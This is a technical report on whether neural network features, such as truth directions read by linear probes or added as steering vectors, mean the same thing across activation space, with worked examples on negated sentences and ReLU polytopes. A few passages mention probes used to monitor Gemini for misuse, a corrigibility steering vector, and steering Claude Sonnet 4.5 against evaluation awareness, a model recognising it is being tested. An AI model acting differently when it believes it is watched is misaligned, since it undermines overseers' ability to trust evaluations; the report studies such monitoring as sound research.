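# Whether Neural Network Features Are Global Directions or Meanings Local to a Region

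## Background: activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A common method treats each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and looks for a direction along which some property of the input, such as the truth of a sentence, varies. Some researchers think such a direction tracks the same property everywhere in the space (the global view). Others think the property it tracks depends on which part of the space the network is using, and so perhaps on the topic, the task or the conversation (the local view).

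Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked at each layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a direction that separates true from false sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the separation was almost perfect. They then scored negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," along the same directions. In layers 4 to 10, false negated sentences ranked above true ones, but in the middle layers the ranking was correct again. The reversal alone doesn't settle the dispute, because it has several possible explanations. The direction's meaning may have changed between the two sets of sentences, the researchers may have found a direction for something that merely accompanies truth in the first set, or the early layers may contain no shared truth direction.

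### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer has two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector $x$ that it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

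$$x^{\text{mid}}_l = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l, \qquad x_l = x^{\text{mid}}_l + \text{FFN}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_l).$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream with a linear projection and adds its output back, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

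In this report, an activation is usually the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. A layer's activation space is the 4,096-dimensional space that contains these vectors, and a region is a part of that space where the activations of related inputs lie. Poulis and colleagues took their activations from the full stop at the end of each sentence. Attention at each position uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the full stop can contain information from the whole sentence.

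The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no more likely to be meaningful than any other directions, because rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have to search for the meaningful directions.

Once they have a direction, a unit vector $u$, they score an activation $x$ on it with a dot product:

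$$u \cdot x = \sum_i u_i x_i = \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. In two dimensions, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(2, 1)$ scores $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ and the activation $(-1, 0.5)$ scores $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$. Points with equal scores lie on a flat surface at right angles to $u$, so a direction and a threshold together cut the entire space in two with one flat boundary. The arithmetic is the same everywhere. The dispute is over whether the score also means the same thing everywhere.

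The dot product of two unit vectors measures how similar their directions are. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero (the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, about 0.016), so even a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

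### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning comes from word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in the word vectors of a recurrent language model,

$$\text{emb}(\text{king}) - \text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{man}) - \text{emb}(\text{woman}).$$

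The same difference vector leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. Even then, accuracy depended on the test. The GloVe word vectors reached 75% on one set of analogies but less than 30% on BATS, a larger set.

The general claim took its current form in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*: networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. If feature $i$ is present with strength $z_i$ and has direction $a_i$, the activation is the weighted sum

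$$x = \sum_i z_i\, a_i.$$

The features may be very complicated functions of the text, and only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connected the claim to practice by noting that, if it holds, one can measure a concept with a linear probe and control it by intervening along its direction. Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

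Lee and colleagues also find the claim that features are directions ambiguous. The strong version, that all features are directions, has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of those features. They therefore want every such claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. A network that learned the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature can matter. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but accuracy reached 99% when they detected whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

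### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, a 4,096-dimensional space would hold at most 4,096 features, which seems far too few for a model that can write about almost anything. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. This causes interference, because the presence of one feature then looks like a faint trace of others. Networks can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that any one text contains only a few of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it represented more of them, with some interference.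 Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, later proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read back every feature, within a fixed error, by dot products. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also separate two vectors that are easy to confuse. A feature's representation vector $a_i$ is what the activation gains when the feature is present. Its probe vector $b_i$ is what an observer uses to read the feature off. The reading comes to

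$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

and the second term is the interference. A good probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, and it need not point along its own. Suppose the feature "cat" has representation vector $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. Anyone who reads "cat" with $(1, 0)$ will get 0.6 from a happy text with no cat in it. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". It leans away from "happy", and in a dataset where happiness never varied it would have no reason to lean. So the best direction for reading a feature can depend on the dataset even when the network represents the feature in exactly the same way throughout.

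### How researchers obtain a direction

The most common tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. They found that the classes in their data became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers. To build a probe, a researcher collects activations for labelled examples and fits a weight vector $w$, usually by logistic regression:

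$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (x - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean training activation and $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to reduce the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Poulis and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on 70% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 30%. The direction is $w$, scaled to length 1. A successful probe establishes that the information is there to read. It does not establish that the network itself makes any use of it.

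A simpler method involves no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this difference of means can disagree with logistic regression. The two can differ when a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to truth's. The second feature cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the difference of means recovers truth's representation vector. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the second feature, because that separates the classes more cleanly. In the cat example, the difference of means would recover $(1, 0)$ and logistic regression a multiple of $(1, -0.75)$. Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally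 well in LLaMA-2 models, but that intervening along the difference of means changed the model's output more.

Steering vectors are used for that kind of intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + cv$, and observes what the model writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained $v$ from a single pair of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

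A direction computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so subtracting their activations removes most of what they share. One of the resulting vectors was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people modify it. Adding this vector raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large multiples of any of these vectors degraded the text. Probe weights can also serve as steering vectors, and *When is Your LLM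 Steerable?* (2026) covers both contrastive vectors and probe weights, each built from 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

All of these methods require someone to choose the feature first and gather examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, as in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*:

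$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It computes how active each learned unit, or latent, is on this activation, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i(x)$, and the penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. After training, a researcher looks at the texts that activate a latent and guesses what it stands for. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons in the feedforward block of a one-layer transformer. Each latent has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that supplies its direction, much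 like the probe vector and representation vector of a feature. The direction $d_i$ stays the same for every input, while $f_i(x)$ changes.

### Measuring transfer with AUROC

To test whether a direction carries over, researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. They usually measure this transfer with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true sentences score 3, 2 and 0.5, and two false ones score 1 and 0. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe no better than chance gets 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the classes perfectly but with the sign reversed, so flipping the direction would give a perfect score. The city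 probe came close to 0 on negated sentences in the early layers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score on a new dataset shifts upwards by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, although a monitor with a fixed threshold might now flag everything. Studies also use different criteria for success. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, count any test AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, so a claim that a probe "generalises" is hard to interpret without the AUROC itself.

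### Why the answer matters in practice

People build probes and steering vectors in one setting and use them in others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs worked on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly. Google drew on these findings for the probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

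Steering raises the same problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, as an example to follow. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the steering vector that worked was the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Applying such a vector across a suite of test scenarios assumes that the direction means the same thing there as it did in the original two prompts.

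## What the global and the local claim each say

The same direction can seem to mean different things in different texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences scoring highest on one direction in the language model BERT shared one theme in one dataset and an unrelated theme in another. To explain this, they distinguished three ways a model's activation space could represent a concept.

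A *global concept* has a direction that works from any starting point. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from anywhere in the space leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that is meaningful only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie. A *local concept* has no direction. The neighbours of the sentence "e=mc²" may well contain numbers and symbols, because the model groups such sentences together, but there is no line along which numbers and symbols keep getting more common. Despite its name, the local view of directions is mostly about dataset-level concepts.

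A local concept can easily look like a global direction. If a cluster of mathematical sentences lies at the edge of the space, the top-scoring sentences on a direction that points towards it will all be mathematical, and a linear probe may separate them from everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that when the top sentences are as close together as nearest neighbours, their similarity alone can't show whether the concept is local or global. But if the theme of the top sentences changes from one dataset to the next, a global concept can't explain their similarity.

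### The claims as statements about a gradient

Let $c(x)$ be the strength of a concept at activation $x$. Its gradient $\nabla c(x)$ points in the direction in which $c$ rises fastest from $x$. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) treats concepts as functions that may or may not be linear. If $c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ at every activation, which gives the familiar picture of a concept as one fixed vector.

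The global claim is that the gradient points the same way everywhere the network operates:

$$\nabla c(x) = \lambda(x)\,u, \qquad \lambda(x) > 0,$$

with one unit vector $u$ for all $x$. Only the length $\lambda(x)$ may vary. The output $p$ of a logistic probe is an example, since its gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$, which shrinks when the probe is confident but never turns.

Within a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), $c$ therefore depends on $x$ only through the score $u \cdot x$. The line between two activations with equal scores is perpendicular to $u$, so $c$ is constant along it. So in region $r$, $c(x) = h_r(u \cdot x)$ for some increasing function $h_r$. A global direction requires the same $u$ in every region, but $h_r$ can differ. If $h_r$ is also the same in every region, a given score corresponds to the same strength in all regions, and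 one threshold works in all of them.

The local claim is that the gradient's direction changes with $x$. For a dataset-level concept, each region has its own direction $u_r$. An example of a local concept is $c(x) = e^{-\lVert x - m\rVert^2}$, where $m$ is the centre of the cluster. Its gradient, $2c(x)(m - x)$, points towards $m$, so it has opposite directions on opposite sides of the cluster.

Under Lee and colleagues' proposed definition, a layer represents a feature linearly over a distribution of inputs if some linear readout keeps the average error on that distribution within a stated tolerance. The global claim is that one readout direction works in every region. The local claim is that each region has its own direction and no single direction works in all of them. Both claims predict a good probe in every region, so finding such probes does not favor either claim.

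Bai and colleagues found that letting the gradient vary helped identify which concepts mattered to a model's predictions. Their best recall among the 30 top-ranked concepts was 6% higher than the best result with fixed vectors. But they fine-tuned the network on concept labels to get their concept functions, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Reading and writing

The gradient of $c$ concerns reading: whether one probe works everywhere. Steering depends on a different function. Let $f(x)$ be what the rest of the network computes from the activation, such as the log-odds of answering "true" rather than "false". Adding a small multiple of a vector $v$ changes it by

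$$f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\nabla f(x) \cdot v.$$

The global claim about writing is that adding $v$ has the same effect at every $x$. Whether it does depends on how later layers respond to the activation. The formula doesn't include $c$.

A global reading direction can exist without a global steering vector. Suppose the activation is $(t, h)$, where $t$ is $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and $h$ is $+1$ if the prompt asks for an honest answer and $-1$ if it asks for a lie. The rest of the network answers "true" with log-odds $t \times h$. The direction $(1, 0)$ reads truth perfectly in both settings. But adding $\varepsilon(1, 0)$, with $\varepsilon > 0$, changes the log-odds by $\varepsilon h$, which pushes the model towards "true" when the prompt asks for honesty and towards "false" when it asks for a lie. No nonzero vector has the same effect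 in every case, because adding $(a, b)$ changes the log-odds by $ah + bt + ab$, which is equal for all four combinations of $t$ and $h$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose an early layer contains no information about whether the sentence is true, and a later layer computes this and writes it along some direction $v$, which only the output reads. The residual stream carries $v$ forward unchanged, so adding it at the early layer has the same effect on every input, even though no probe at that layer can predict whether the sentence is true better than chance.

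In real models too, it seems that a direction can work well for reading a feature but not for writing it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained one direction on many kinds of truth and deception together, and it classified every kind with an accuracy of at least 0.85. When they steered a smaller model along such a direction, correct answers to factual questions became slightly *less* likely relative to incorrect ones. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly raised this relative likelihood slightly.

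A steering method can also let the vector vary. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies text-to-image models, describes a concept as a path $\gamma(z)$ through activation space, where $z$ is the concept's strength. To raise the strength by $\alpha$, the method adds

$$\gamma(z + \alpha) - \gamma(z).$$

On a straight path, $\gamma(z) = a + zw$, this is $\alpha w$ wherever the activation starts. On a curved path, it changes with the starting point. For example, if a model places spring at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$, moving one season later means adding $(-1, 1)$ in spring but $(-1, -1)$ in summer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, even within a single training set, the linear steering direction that works best differs between regions of activation space.

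At the last layer, the case for global directions is much stronger. There the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are $x \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$, where each $\gamma$ is now the output vector for a word. Adding $v$ changes them by $v \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$ for every $x$. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use this structure to prove that if all the word pairs for a concept differ along a common direction, that direction can be used to read the concept in every context. They also give conditions under which adding a vector changes the concept in every context without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. As Lee and colleagues point out, these guarantees cover only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure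 and the most effective steering in the middle layers.

Even when both global claims hold, the reading vector and the writing vector can differ. Park and colleagues show that the writing vector for one concept has to be perpendicular to the reading vectors of the concepts it should not change. In the earlier example, the reading vectors are $(1, -0.75)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1.25)$ for "happy". Adding the representation vector of "cat", $(1, 0)$, raises the "cat" reading by 1 and does not change the "happy" reading. Steering with the "cat" reading vector instead also lowers the "happy" reading by about 0.94.

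Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that the angle between a probe and a steering vector depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose someone multiplies the second coordinate of the last layer's activations by ten and divides the matching output weights by ten. The model's predictions stay the same, but a steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 10)$ and a probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.1)$, so their cosine falls from 1 to about 0.2. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's own coordinates are facts about that model, but they want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from them.

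### Three worked examples

The reading claim is easier to test, and three two-dimensional examples show how it can fail. Let $t$ be truth, as before, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. The product $ts$ is then $+1$ when the city and the country in the sentence belong together. The last three columns give the activation in each example.

| Sentence | $t$ | $s$ | $(t, 2ts)$ | $(s, 2ts)$ | $(t + 3s, 0)$ |
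|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−4, 0) |

#### A shared direction that the probe misses

In the first example, the activation is $(t, 2ts)$, so the network represents both whether the sentence is true and whether the city and country match. In affirmative sentences, the two always agree. The difference of means for these sentences is $(1, 2) - (-1, -2) = (2, 4)$, which gives the probe $(1, 2)$. It scores true affirmative sentences $+5$ and false ones $-5$. It scores true negated sentences $1 - 4 = -3$ and false ones $+3$, so its AUROC falls from 1 on affirmative sentences to 0 on negated ones.

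A global direction still exists, since $(1, 0)$ reads off $t$ in all four cases. The probe missed it because any readout $ax_1 + bx_2$ with $a + 2b = 1$ gives the correct $t$ on affirmative sentences, and infinitely many readouts satisfy that equation. More affirmative sentences of the same kind would not have helped, but negated sentences add the condition $a - 2b = 1$, and only $(1, 0)$ satisfies both equations. Marks and Tegmark described this kind of confusion in general terms and predicted that training on statements together with their negations would improve generalisation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a similar pattern in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones, while a direction that combined both kinds reached 0.95 on the negated ones.

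#### No shared direction

In the second example, the activation is $(s, 2ts)$. The network represents the sentence's polarity and whether the city and country match, but hasn't yet combined them to determine whether the sentence is true. The direction $(0, 1)$ tracks truth perfectly for affirmative sentences, and $(0, -1)$ does so for negated ones.

No single linear probe works for both. A probe $(a, b)$ gives the two true sentences scores of $a + 2b$ and $-(a + 2b)$, and the two false ones $a - 2b$ and $-(a - 2b)$. Both pairs average zero, so no probe can score every true sentence above every false one. The pooled AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every direction. Accuracy can be misleading because a well-placed threshold still classifies three of the four sentences correctly. The information is present, but recovering it takes a nonlinear operation, such as multiplying the coordinates, since $x_1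 x_2 / 2 = t$.

The direction $(0, 1)$ indicates whether the city and country belong together in both regions, but its relation to truth reverses between them. The Othello network was similar, in that the colour of a piece depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and linear probes read colour poorly. So a defender of the global view can reasonably say that $(0, 1)$ has one meaning throughout, but not that truth has a global direction at this layer.

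#### A shared direction with a moving threshold

In the third example, the activation is $(t + 3s, 0)$. Along the direction $(1, 0)$, affirmative sentences score 4 if true and 2 if false, and negated ones score −2 if true and −4 if false. The direction therefore has an AUROC of 1 within each region. Pooling the regions lowers it to 0.75, because false affirmative sentences score higher than true negated ones. A threshold of 3 classifies every affirmative sentence correctly but labels every negated sentence false.

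Truth is $x_1 - 3$ in one region and $x_1 + 3$ in the other, so its gradient is the same in both and only the constant differs. If the second coordinate held the polarity $s$, making the activation $(t + 3s, s)$, the probe $(1, -3)$ would subtract the shift and a single threshold would work in both regions.

### Telling the cases apart in real data

A failed transfer, or a low pooled score, fits more than one of these cases. The table gives the AUROC for each example.

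| | $(t, 2ts)$ | $(s, 2ts)$ | $(t + 3s, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative probe on affirmative sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Affirmative probe on negated sentences | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Affirmative probe on both, pooled | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Best shared direction, average over the two regions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

To tell the global claim from the local one, a researcher needs true and false examples from both regions, with some facts held back for testing. The researcher should first fit a separate probe in each region and check that it works there. If a probe fails in its own region, the layer may not contain the information in linear form, or there may be too little data. In either case, testing whether the probe transfers to the other region would reveal little.

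Next, the researcher should score each probe within the other region. If the AUROC stays near 1, the regions share a direction, and any remaining errors come from the threshold. If the AUROC falls, the researcher should fit one direction to both regions together, with a separate constant for each region so that a shift in scores doesn't count as a failure. If this joint direction ranks the held-back examples correctly in both regions, a shared direction exists and the original probes missed it. If the joint direction fails despite plenty of data, while the separate probes succeed in their own regions, the feature has no shared linear direction at that layer.

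The angle between the two regional directions is a poor substitute for this test. In the first example, the directions $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have a cosine of −0.6, but a perfect shared direction exists. If two unit directions are at an angle $\varphi$, their normalised sum keeps a fraction $\cos(\varphi/2)$ of the separation between the class averages in each region, which is about 0.45 for a cosine of −0.6. The fraction is zero only when the directions are exactly opposite, as in the second example. Whether a smaller separation is enough depends on how much the activations vary along the new direction for other reasons.

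This also means that a joint probe can succeed even when the regions share no truth direction. Suppose ten regions have ten mutually perpendicular truth directions. Their normalised sum still keeps $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32%, of the separation in each region, which may be enough if the classes are far apart. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction might be a combination of this kind. A researcher can check by leaving one region out of the joint fit and testing the probe on it. Success there is good evidence that the regions share a direction. Failure is harder to interpret, because the training regions may all have contained the same misleading correlation, as the affirmative sentences did in the first example.

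## Why network nonlinearity could make meaning depend on location

If the rest of the network were linear, computing $f(x) = Ax + b$, adding a vector $v$ to an activation $x$ would change the output by $Av$ for every $x$. Real networks also contain nonlinear units, and even the simplest kind, the ReLU, makes the effect of adding $v$ depend on $x$.

### How ReLU units cut up activation space

A ReLU unit computes $w \cdot x + \beta$ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The flat surface where $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$ splits activation space into a half where the unit is on and a half where it is off. A layer of $N$ units makes $N$ such cuts, which divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, some of which extend to infinity. No unit switches on or off within a polytope.

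Suppose a layer has weights $W$ and biases $\beta$, and the network multiplies its outputs by a matrix $V$ and adds a constant $c$. For polytope $k$, let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Everywhere in that polytope,

$$f(x) = V D_k (Wx + \beta) + c = A_k x + b_k, \qquad A_k = V D_k W, \quad b_k = V D_k \beta + c.$$

This is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The same reasoning covers deeper networks, because within one polytope of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are affine in $x$, so its units make flat cuts too. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern of unit states form a single convex polytope.

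If $x$ and $x + v$ lie in the same polytope $k$, adding $v$ changes the output by $A_k v$. If the straight path between them crosses several polytopes, the change is $\sum_k \tau_k A_k v$, where $\tau_k$ is the fraction of the path inside polytope $k$.

Two units are enough to produce the reversal in the earlier example of honest and lying prompts. Let $x_1$ be the truth of the sentence, $+1$ or $-1$ as before, and let $x_2$ be $+2$ if the prompt asks for honesty and $-2$ if it asks for a lie. Suppose the rest of the network computes the log-odds of answering "true" as

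$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_2.$$

Call the two units P and Q. Their boundaries are the two diagonals of the plane, which make four polytopes.

| Units on | Where | $g(x)$ | Effect of adding a small $\varepsilon(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | $x_2 > \lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $x_1$ | $+\varepsilon$ |
| Q only | $x_2 < -\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $-x_1$ | $-\varepsilon$ |
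| Both | $x_1 > \lvert x_2 \rvert$ | $x_2$ | 0 |
| Neither | $x_1 < -\lvert x_2 \rvert$ | $-x_2$ | 0 |

Prompts that ask for honesty all fall in the top row and prompts that ask for a lie all fall in the row below it, so adding the same vector has opposite effects on the two groups. $(1, 0)$ still reads truth perfectly in both rows. The polytopes determine what later layers do with a direction, which is the writing question, but not whether the direction carries the same information everywhere.

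### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses this geometry to argue against treating directions as globally meaningful. If an activation's direction determines its meaning and its length determines only intensity, multiplying it by a positive constant should make its features stronger or weaker without changing which features are present. But in a ReLU network, scaling can push a later unit over its threshold. Suppose two later units compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2)$. The activation $(2, 1)$ gives $(2, 0)$, but tripling it to $(6, 3)$ gives $(6, 1)$. The second unit is now active, even though the earlier activation's direction hasn't changed.

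"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" shows the effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Scaling up a hidden activation from a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. The paper concludes that a direction needs a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which it represents the right feature. The view that features are directions doesn't specify this range, and the paper proposes that polytope boundaries might. It also acknowledges that the result gives some support to the directions view, because the new label was still a big cat.

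Neighboring polytopes differ in the state of one unit, so their affine maps should be similar unless that unit's weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore expected meaning to belong to groups of nearby polytopes, and tested three predictions.

#### Do small regions have a single meaning?

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points, to group activations from InceptionV1 and from the feedforward blocks of the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a particular kind of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA sequences or a particular emotional state in GPT-2. The paper then replaced each activation with a code that had a 1 for every unit that was on and a 0 for every unit that was off. Clustering these codes also produced coherent groups, including one for decimal points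 and one for spans of time.

These results show that similar inputs lie close together, which the global view also predicts, but not that any one direction changes meaning between clusters. To test that, a researcher would have to score activations from different clusters on the same direction and check whether high scores meant different things in each.

Another experiment by Black and colleagues tests this more directly, and its result favors global directions. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few non-negative parts. For each direction, they looked at which clusters the best-aligned activations came from. The directions had largely consistent meanings, as did some directions in InceptionV1. They concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes of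 a layer.

#### Do boundaries separate meanings?

If boundaries reflect meaning, there should be more of them between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Activations from different classes also tend to be further apart, so Black and colleagues measured density, which is the number of units whose state differs between two activations divided by the distance between those activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower within classes than between them, and the gap widened in later layers. An untrained network did not have lower density within classes.

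The gap was statistically significant ($t = -14.7$, $p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$), but they describe it as small. With that many image pairs, even a slight difference gives a tiny p-value. Most boundaries evidently have little to do with the image's class.

#### Do boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid?

The results mostly contradicted Black and colleagues' expectation that the predicted class would change where a scaled activation crossed many boundaries. Boundary density peaked roughly halfway between the origin and the activation, and it fell as they scaled the activation up. The predicted class still changed repeatedly at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. They suggest that boundaries mark only the inner limit of a direction's valid range. The peak also appeared when they scaled random noise, so it isn't specific to meaningful directions.

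### Why directions might survive the nonlinearity

Transformers have a safeguard against the scaling problem that InceptionV1 lacks. Before each block reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard length. In a common form,

$$\text{norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \text{norm}(\alpha x) = \text{norm}(x) \text{ for every } \alpha > 0,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The next block receives exactly the same input however much a researcher scales the activation. The rescaling factor also depends on every feature present, so a code that relied on exact lengths would be fragile, and training should favor directions instead. Measurements fit this expectation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that activations vary mainly in direction rather than in length. Scaling still has some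 effect in a transformer, because each block adds an update of the usual size to a stream that is now longer or shorter, which changes the mixture that later blocks read.

But normalisation doesn't make the affine maps equal. Units P and Q have no biases, so their boundaries pass through the origin and scaling never moves an activation from one polytope to another. Each polytope is a wedge containing a range of directions, and the vector $(1, 0)$ still has opposite effects in opposite wedges. So normalisation largely answers the argument from scaling, but not the argument from local affine maps.

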